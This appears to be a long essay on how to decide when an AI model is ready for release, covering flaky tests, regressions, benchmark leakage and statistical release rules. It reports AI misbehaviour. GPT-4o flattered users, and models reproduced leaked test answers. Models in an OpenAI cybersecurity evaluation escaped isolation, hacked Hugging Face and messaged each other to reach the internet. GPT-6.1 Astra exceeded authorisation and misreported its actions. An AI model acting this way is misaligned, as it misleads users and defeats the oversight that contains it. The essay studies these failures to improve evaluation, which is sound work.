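This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its checks before a release. Staff run offline evaluations of safety and of skills such as mathematics and programming, experts try the model by hand, and a small number of users receive it in a trial.

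*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and gave a handful of the highest-scoring ones to some users. Those users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

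The behaviour that worried this team is called sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people or agree with them whatever the merits. None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured it, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against good scores. The company relied on the scores and completed the release on 25 April. Users complained straight away. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

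In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. He argues that having so many makes it easy to believe they are complete and to underweight whatever they leave out.

Tests for every written rule cover only the failures that somebody has thought to forbid. Sycophancy was one of these. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, so it is fair to criticise OpenAI for not having a test. An aviation team, which has to write tests for every requirement, would have noticed the gap, and OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. But it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 started doing it.

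The trial with users also shows that a representative sample may not be enough. Its inputs came from real conversations, so their distribution was about right, but its oracle was users' approval, which is a poor way to detect flattery.

### Whether a test gives the same verdict each time

According to Google engineers Ziftci and Cavalcanti, a key assumption of regression testing is that a test run twice on the same code in the same configuration gives the same result both times. Flaky tests break this assumption, and large software companies have many of them.

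According to *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016), every test for a project had to pass before Google released it. But about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so about 15 would fail for no good reason each time. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of the cases where a passing test started to fail. Developers learned to dismiss failures, including some that were real.

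GitHub had the same problem as Google. *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) reports that flaky tests had caused at least one failed build for one in every 11 changes to GitHub's main program. The company then cut the problem by a factor of 18. Newer tools may be making it worse again. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) found that tests language models wrote for database systems were often more likely to be flaky than the existing tests.

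A small amount of randomness is enough to defeat the all-pass rule. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests, the system passes each one with probability 0.999, and the results are independent. The chance that they all pass is:

0.999^1,000 = 37%

If the team may run the whole suite up to three times and release after any green run, the chance rises to:

1 − (1 − 0.37)³ = 75%

The model is the same whether the suite comes out red or green. Teams can also repeat only the tests that failed. Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it counted as a failure only if it failed three times in a row. The choice between these policies makes an enormous difference:

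| Chance of passing each test | All green in one run | All green in at least one of three runs | All green with up to three attempts per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 75% | Over 99.99% |
| 99% | 0.004% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 90% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 37% |

With three attempts per test, a model that gives a bad answer 1% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that does so 0.01% of the time. Even a model that fails 10% of the time passes every test more than a third of the time.

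Repeating a flaky test of ordinary software is reasonable if the cause is outside the program, such as a slow network in the test environment. Even then it is risky. Micco warns that setting flaky tests aside can hide a real race condition, a bug that appears only when two parts of a program run in a particular order. With a language model, the variation is usually in the product itself. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund doesn't get two more attempts, so the shop should count the failures instead of retrying until the test passes.

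### Whether a change has limited effects

If a programmer changes the refund for days 31 to 60, the age check for wine will still work, because the two functions share no code. Connections between functions are harder to see in large programs, but engineers can trace them, and tools can use them to choose which tests to run after a change.

New training adjusts parameters that affect answers on every subject. An average score can conceal the damage. Suppose the shop tests two versions of its model on the same 1,000 questions, and the score rises from 90% to 92%. The new version might have repaired 20 answers and broken none. It might also have repaired 50 and broken 30:

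900 + 50 − 30 = 920

The all-pass rule would reject both versions, since each still gives at least 80 wrong answers. A team that looks only at the average would accept the new version without noticing the 30 regressions. Those regressions may matter more to the shop than 30 old mistakes, because customers and staff rely on the answers that used to be right. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates the same problem with two updates that change accuracy equally, although one breaks one item in ten and the other breaks three in ten.

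Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 256 medical questions and then tested it on science, common sense and arithmetic. On average, 3.56% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% changed from wrong to right. These changes almost cancelled out, raising the average score by 0.05 points, so anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the medical training had not affected these other skills.

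Larger updates show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared six pairs of old and new versions of open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 points, but the new versions failed some questions that the old ones had got right. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In the study's five main comparisons, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems on one programming benchmark, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

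Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal to predict which answers an update would break. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions. On harder mathematics and programming, measuring how far the two versions' probabilities had moved apart often helped. No signal worked best everywhere. The models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning, so the rates may be lower for the leading models.

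Counting regressions this way can mislead the shop, because a model's answers can vary randomly between runs. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right, two runs of the same version will differ on about 180 of them. About 90 will look like regressions and about 90 like fixes. The shop should therefore run each suspicious question several times on both versions before concluding that the update caused the change.

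Developers can make regressions rarer, but they still have to look for them across everything the model does. In another experiment by Cho and colleagues, a smaller model gained 12 points on a new task and kept 97% of its earlier correct answers when training changed the parameters in very small steps. With steps 30 times as large, it gained less than 10 points and kept 82%. Mixing practice on old tasks into the training also helped preserve skills, even those the practice didn't include. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer regressions in image classifiers with no loss of overall accuracy.

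Changing a model's instructions can affect its behavior as widely as changing its parameters. In April 2026, Anthropic was preparing to release its model Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, a programming agent. The model tended to write at length, so the team added an instruction limiting its text to 25 words between actions and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April.

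Users had been complaining about Claude Code for weeks, and the complaints turned out to have several causes. While investigating, the engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the previous model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the limit from the instructions on 20 April.

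A 3% drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks. But the drop appeared in both models, and a model could plausibly write worse code when it has less room to explain what it is doing. The weeks without a visible regression were weaker evidence than they seemed. In its earlier comparison of two versions, the shop needed about 780 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop, and those questions had to involve the skill that got worse.

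Changes can also combine badly. The GPT-4o update included new ways to use feedback from users, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The usual remedy is to test the parts together, and OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before release, but it missed the problem because none of the tests measured sycophancy.

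### Whether each failure is a defect that somebody can fix alone

When the refund calculator fails a test, the cause is usually a coding mistake, and correcting one line makes the test pass. When a model fails a test, evaluators should first check whether the test itself is right.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model has to fix a reported bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems (about 82).

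In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, although the description never mentioned that name, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail. This requirement caused no trouble in the original project, where the tests only had to check one programmer's solution, but it became a flaw when evaluators used the same tests to judge every possible solution.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Under the all-pass rule, a model that solved every problem correctly would still fail either benchmark unless it also guessed the details that the task descriptions left out.

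Even when the model is at fault, there may be no way to fix one failure without affecting other behavior. Suppose the shop's model gives in to customers who insist, without evidence, that their parcel arrived last week. The shop could train it to reject such claims. But the model should accept the claim from a customer who sends a delivery receipt, and the training may make that less likely.

Ma, Zou and colleagues tested for this side effect in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). They asked a model a question. If it answered correctly, they said they thought the answer was something else and asked whether it was sure. If it answered incorrectly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

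The researchers then trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist unsupported pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training made Llama-3.1-8B 33 percentage points less likely to abandon right answers, but also about 50 points less likely to correct wrong answers when it saw evidence. Training the models on both behaviours together helped, but a trade-off remained in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

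The two behaviours seem to depend on many of the same parts of the network, which would explain why it is hard to change one without changing the other. Larger models may separate them better. The shop can at least test for the side effect by pairing each question about an unfounded claim with one where the customer has proof.

Some complaints come from a trade-off rather than a defect. In March 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long pauses made the program look frozen. In its tests, most tasks had slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users preferred better results, and Anthropic reversed the change in April. Programmers don't normally expect a faster refund calculator to get more refunds wrong, although ordinary software has trade-offs like this too.

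### Whether somebody optimised the system for the tests

A programmer could make the refund calculator pass its five tests by hard-coding the expected refund for each one. The program would be useless for other prices, but a colleague who read the code would notice immediately. Training can produce a similar result without anyone intending it, and nobody can detect it by reading the parameters.

In its GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the trial before release, it judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, even if it does so by flattering people. The good result was therefore much weaker evidence than it would have been for a model trained differently.

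More directly, test questions and their answers can end up in the training data. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some of the problems.

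*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures how far this has gone in four open base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training). Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after it had answered. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, then wrote the next questions from the same test in their original order, with the right answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the typo "examble".

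The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out both the complete question and the reference answer. By this strict standard, 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval and 80% of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K had leaked to ERNIE. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9% for HumanEval and under 1% for GSM8K.

To see how much this affected the scores, the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong:

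| Base model | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Score with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjusted score is probably too low, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. But a model can also benefit from training items that it doesn't reproduce word for word. The adjustment is better evidence that ERNIE's lead is unreliable than that ERNIE is the worst of the four.

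The same study found signs of leakage in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a programming agent. One task asked for music in the style of a Bach chorale but gave no limits for the singers' voices. When researchers asked the agent to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. In 9 of 63 tasks, it mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests while solving the task normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68% when researchers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks from another benchmark. Some of that fall may be because the altered tasks were harder.

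An agent can also find the answers during the test. NIST describes agents that looked through the history of a SWE-bench project and learned about its later versions. A programmer fixing a new bug has no later version to consult, so success achieved this way doesn't predict success at work.

The obvious remedy is to keep the test secret, as NIST does in its July 2026 programme, AI Technology Evaluation. Under the plan (NIST, 2026), organisations submit private datasets, each with a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in its own closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and aims to reach hundreds of tests.

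Keeping a test secret guards against leakage but doesn't make the test representative. The first three tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. For the shop, a few hundred recent questions that nobody has used to adjust the model would be more informative than any of these tasks. The shop would have to replace the questions from time to time, before repeated adjustments fitted the model to them.

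### The best case for the all-pass rule

Shipping when every test passes works for the parts of an AI product that ordinary code can check. Suppose the shop's model has to write each refund request in a fixed format so that the payment program can read it. A few lines of code can check the format and ask the model to try again if it is wrong. If the model gets the format right 99% of the time and its attempts are independent, three attempts in a row will fail about once in a million requests, and the software can then pass the customer to an employee. Retrying is legitimate here because the product also retries when customers use it. The shop can require the checking code to pass every test before release.

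Permissions, such as the payment limit that Panayotov would keep outside the model, are similar. The same approach works for any task where a program can check each answer before anyone relies on it. When a model writes a mathematical proof for a proof checker, its mistakes waste time, but the checker rejects any invalid proof.

The all-pass rule is also a good defence against known failures. If the model once promised a refund after 90 days, the shop can add that question and several rewordings to a permanent set, and run each one many times before every release. Passing wouldn't prove that the wider problem was fixed. But if the old failure came back, the shop would have a clear reason to stop the release, even if the new version had a better average score. A similar evaluation for sycophancy might have stopped the GPT-4o update.

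Defenders of the rule can add that ordinary software also breaks the premises, and teams use the rule anyway. A second problem in Claude Code, an ordinary programming mistake, supports them. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning after every later message in that session. The model gradually lost the record of why it was doing things, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

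The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests of small parts of the program, end-to-end tests of the whole, and use by Anthropic's own staff. To expose it, someone would have to leave a session idle for an hour and then send at least two messages, because the correct and faulty programs both delete the old reasoning after the first message. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

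Passing every test can be misleading for both conventional software and learned systems, but they differ mostly in what engineers can do about it. In conventional software, engineers can often trace a flaky test to its cause and fix it. They can follow a change through the code to see what else depends on it, and a reviewer can spot a program that only returns hard-coded answers to the tests. This takes effort and sometimes fails in a large program, but each repair makes the next passing result more trustworthy. Developers can't trace a change through a model's parameters in this way, so they have to sample the model's answers to find out which ones the change has affected.

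The two Claude Code problems show this difference within one product. Once the engineers understood the caching bug, they could say which sessions it affected, correct the code, and write a test that would fail if the same mistake returned. They also removed the length limit quickly, but they had learned much less about it. The lower score on one evaluation didn't show which users' tasks had suffered, or whether a limit of 50 words would have been harmless. To test a 50-word limit, they would have to rerun the evaluations with the new wording. Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

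## Release rules that use statistical evidence

A broad set of evaluations gives a team a list of rates with error bars, but the team still has to decide whether to release. People who want the release can talk themselves into accepting almost any result, so it helps to write down the release rule before anyone sees the numbers. The rule has to state how good the result must be and how sure the team must be of it.

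### A minimum success rate

Under one kind of rule, the team releases a version only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate is above a required minimum.

Suppose the shop requires 90%. Its customer-service model got 470 out of 500 questions right, and the model in Hughes's example got 47 out of 50. Both scored 94%, but the Wilson formula gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 92% for the first and 86% for the second, so only the first passes. "One-sided" means that the whole 5% chance of error is for the case the shop worries about, a true rate below the bound. The usual formula then subtracts 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96.

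For a rare and serious failure, the shop can set a limit on the upper bound of the failure rate. If it tolerates at most one leaked address in 1,000 conversations, it needs about 3,000 test conversations with no leaks.

### Not much worse than the old version

The shop may have no good reason to choose 90% over 88%. A non-inferiority rule instead uses the old version already in service as the standard. The shop releases the new version if it is confident that its success rate is not lower than the old version's by more than a margin m.

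As in the earlier paired comparison, both versions answer the same questions. The shop subtracts 1.645 paired standard errors from the change in the success rate and checks whether the result is above −m. With m at 1 point, two tests might turn out like this:

| | 4,000 shared questions | 1,000 shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Newly wrong | 110 | 27 |
| Newly right | 100 | 25 |
| Change in success rate | −0.25 points | −0.20 points |
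| Standard error | 0.36 points | 0.72 points |
| One-sided 95% lower bound | −0.85 points | −1.39 points |
| Decision | Release | Hold |

The shop holds back the version with the smaller measured loss because 1,000 questions are too few to rule out a loss of more than one point. It can test that version on more questions and decide again, if it planned in advance for a second analysis.

A team that releases whenever it finds no significant drop uses a much weaker rule. In the earlier example with 500 separate questions per version, that team would miss a three-point drop about two times in three. It would miss the drop even more often if it tested fewer questions.

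### The two errors and what they cost

The shop can make two mistakes: holding back a good version or releasing a bad one. If the versions differ on 5.25% of questions, as in the larger test, the one-point rule works out like this:

| True change in success rate | Chance of release with 1,000 questions | Chance of release with 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| No change | 40% | 87% |
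| Half a point worse | 17% | 40% |
| 1 point worse | 5% | 5% |
| 2 points worse | 0.1% | Almost 0% |

The confidence level fixes the 5% in the fourth row, whatever the sample size. More questions mainly protect good versions. For a 90% chance of releasing a version that is exactly as good as the old one, the shop needs:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.0525 / 0.01² ≈ 4,500

Halving the margin to half a point would raise this to about 18,000.

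Costs can help set both m and n. Suppose the new version is 5 cents cheaper per conversation and a bad answer costs €5 on average. A one-point loss then costs 0.01 × €5 = 5 cents per conversation, which cancels the saving, so m should be at most 1 point. If the shop has a million conversations a year, the new version saves €50,000 a year. Testing 4,000 questions instead of 1,000 raises the chance of releasing an equally good version by 47 points, which is worth about €24,000 in the first year. At 50 cents to run and grade each question, the extra 3,000 questions cost €1,500.

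A shop that trusted these prices completely wouldn't need a confidence bound. The version that lost 0.2 points on 1,000 questions probably costs 1 cent per conversation in bad answers and saves 5 cents, so releasing it looks worthwhile. Requiring 95% confidence makes sense if some of the harm falls on customers, or is hard to put a price on or undo. It may be too strict for a cheap, reversible change.

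### Many small losses

The non-inferiority rule can let small losses add up over repeated releases. If it allows each release's success rate to be one percentage point lower than the previous release's, ten releases can lower the rate from 94% to 84%.

Larger samples make it more likely that a series of slightly worse versions will pass. With 4,000 questions, a version that is half a point worse passes 40% of the time. With 40,000, it passes more than 99% of the time, and ten such releases in a row lose five points. The shop should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the best version it has ever released, and set a single limit on the total loss from that reference. It has to rerun the reference version whenever it replaces the questions. A minimum success rate is a useful additional safeguard.

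Repeated attempts cause a different problem. If the shop tests ten candidates that are each one point worse, using new questions for each, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one.

### The capability index

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, turn the threshold rule into a single number. They borrow the capability index from manufacturing, where it compares a process's distance from a specification limit with the spread of its output. For a minimum success rate, their version is:

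index = (average − required minimum) / (average − lower confidence bound)

An index above 1 means the lower bound is above the required minimum. Albertini and colleagues call anything below 1 unacceptable and anything above 2 excellent. They use a 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% outside on each side, so passing is slightly harder than with the shop's one-sided bound.

The method was tried on two systems from industry. One uses photographs to estimate the free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms. An estimate counts as right if it falls within a range an expert worked out by hand. The company required 70% of estimates to be right, and the system got 35 out of 42 (83%) right. It failed on photographs with shadows, fog on the camera, or containers the same colour as the deck.

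To get an interval, the researchers used bootstrapping. They drew 42 results at random from the original 42, putting each one back before drawing the next, and calculated the success rate. They did this 1,000 times. The average was 83.4%, and the middle 95% of the rates ran from 71.4% to 92.9%:

index = (83.4 − 70) / (83.4 − 71.4) ≈ 1.12

The researchers concluded that the company could consider deploying the system but should keep monitoring it.

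The other system detects credit card fraud. The company required it to catch 98% of frauds, and it caught 8,951 out of 9,033, or 99.1%. The researchers reported an interval from 98.55% to 99.67% and an index of 1.98. That interval is nearly three times as wide as the one 9,033 independent cases would give. The narrower interval would give an index of about 5.6.

This difference points to a problem with the bands, because the index grows with the sample size even if the system stays the same. If the cargo system had got 140 out of 168 photographs right, the same success rate as before, its index would have risen above 2 and its rating to "excellent". In a factory, the index describes how much individual parts vary, and measuring more parts doesn't systematically raise it. Here the index depends on both the success rate and the number of tests, so a team should report the success rate and the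 interval alongside it.

Four practitioners reviewed the method and mostly liked it, though two of them had led the projects in the case study. One asked what the index adds when the average is so far from the limit that the decision is obvious. Another said the method needs a single measure that captures everything the business cares about. The 98% requirement in the fraud example is not such a measure, because it doesn't count false alarms. The system flagged 10,365 legitimate transactions, more than the number of frauds it caught, and a system that flagged every transaction would meet the requirement perfectly. The company would also need to set an upper limit on false alarms, which the method allows.

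### Sampling until the estimate is precise

A team can keep testing until the confidence interval is narrow enough, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes this for software engineering tasks. The tester chooses a minimum number of runs, a maximum interval width and a token budget. After the minimum number of runs, the tester adds one run at a time, recalculates the interval after each, and stops when the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. For pass-or-fail results, Ortin uses the Wilson interval.

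The number of runs needed then depends on how much the results vary. For an interval 10 points wide, a system that succeeds half the time needs about 380 runs, while one that succeeds 94% of the time needs about 90. Ortin's procedure repeats the same prompt, but the shop should draw a new question for each run.

The target width has to suit the failure. If the shop were testing for leaked addresses with a 10-point target, it could stop after 35 clean conversations, even though the failure rate might still be nearly 10%.

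The team should also stop testing when the estimate is precise enough, not when it first crosses the release threshold. Suppose a version's true success rate is exactly at the minimum. If the team checks the lower bound after each of ten equal batches and releases the first time it passes, the chance of a wrong release rises from 5% with a single check to about 17%. Statisticians have stricter limits for repeated checks, but the team has to choose one before testing starts.

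### A combined release plan

No single rule suits a whole AI product. The shop could use a plan like this:

| What the shop checks | Evidence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payment program, refund calculator, message format | Ordinary test suites | Every test passes |
| Requests the model must refuse | 40 requests, 60 runs each | One failure stops the release until somebody has investigated it |
| Everyday questions | 4,000 recent questions, answered by both versions | At most 1 point worse than the old version and the reference version |
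| Small groups of customers | A separate sample for each language | A minimum success rate for each |
| Problems that nobody has thought to measure | Experienced staff read 200 conversations | Any of them can block the release |

Each extra statistical rule makes it harder for a good version to pass. If an equally good version has an 87% chance of passing each of five independent rules, it has only a 50% chance of passing them all. Good versions then fail by chance, as they do with a flaky test suite. The shop can avoid this by using few statistical rules and enough questions for each.

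The staff need the power to block a release because people in meetings usually give more weight to a number than to an impression, as they did before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update. The staff will sometimes be wrong, and their veto will then delay a release unnecessarily. After a block, the shop should try to turn the complaint into an evaluation so that it can check whether the next version is better.

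A version that passes can go through a gradual rollout. The shop might give it to 1% of customers for a week, then 10%, then everyone, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. If the shop picks these customers at random, it can compare the two versions on the same week's traffic, which it can't do with a sample of old conversations. It can measure purchases and complaints as well as the quality of answers.

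A small business learns very little from the first stage. With about 20,000 conversations a week, 1% is 200. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has an 18% chance of appearing among them, and an 86% chance of appearing among the 2,000 conversations in a week at 10%. At 10%, the fault would affect about two customers a week, compared with 20 at full release. Someone also has to notice the fault, so the business needs to grade a sample of live conversations and decide in advance what result would make it return to the previous version.

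Rolling back also requires the shop to have kept the old version and its instructions. A rollback stops further harm but can't undo harm already done, such as the model revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner. For failures like this, the shop needs safeguards in place before the first customer uses the system, for example software that never gives the model other people's addresses.

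### Harm before release

A rollout also can't help if a model does damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target it.

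日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. A rule about public release would therefore not have applied to it, however strict the rule's threshold. The agents used an internal service for software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

OpenAI has since added decisions at earlier points. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or hold back a release.

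During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and replays old programming tasks to see how it behaves. Evidence from staff use then informs the public release. The most capable models also need tests by outsiders, and OpenAI continues to look for misuse after release.

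The reviews depend on written arguments as well as scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes a safety case as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence. For the shop, a safety case about leaks might argue that the model sees only the current customer's records, that all tests of the access controls pass, and that 3,000 conversations produced no leak. A reader can challenge each step, including assumptions that error bars don't account for. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

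### Who decides, and against what standard

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework also sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. Deciding whether a risk is sufficiently small still requires judgement.

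Unlike the shop's minimum success rate, a capability threshold brings stricter requirements when a model scores better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The dangerous mistake here is to underestimate the model, so a statistical rule should use the upper bound on its ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' policies and was published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It lists a related commitment that the policies share, which is to run evaluations in a way that doesn't underestimate what a model can do. The policies also include conditions for halting development.

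On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within what the user had authorised and one of accurately reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). This resembles a non-inferiority rule applied to particular behaviours instead of an overall average.

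Outsiders had little basis for checking the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's supported the decision but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem, and he wanted evidence from beyond those tests. A developer can provide some of that evidence by keeping a second set of evaluations that nobody uses while fixing the model.

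Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objects that a private company shouldn't be making this decision. This is a serious objection because the company that bears the cost of a delay also chooses the margin, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. In November, OpenAI began letting outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This should make the evidence more trustworthy, but it doesn't let the assessors make the decision.

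Official guidance covers how to produce an estimate in much more detail than how to act on it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

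In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still links to the January draft. It recommends that evaluators first define what they are measuring, check that they have enough questions to detect the differences they care about, make the test resemble real use, and compare automated graders with human judgements on a representative sample. It explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, so following it improves the estimate of the failure rate but gives evaluators no guidance on how high a rate is acceptable.
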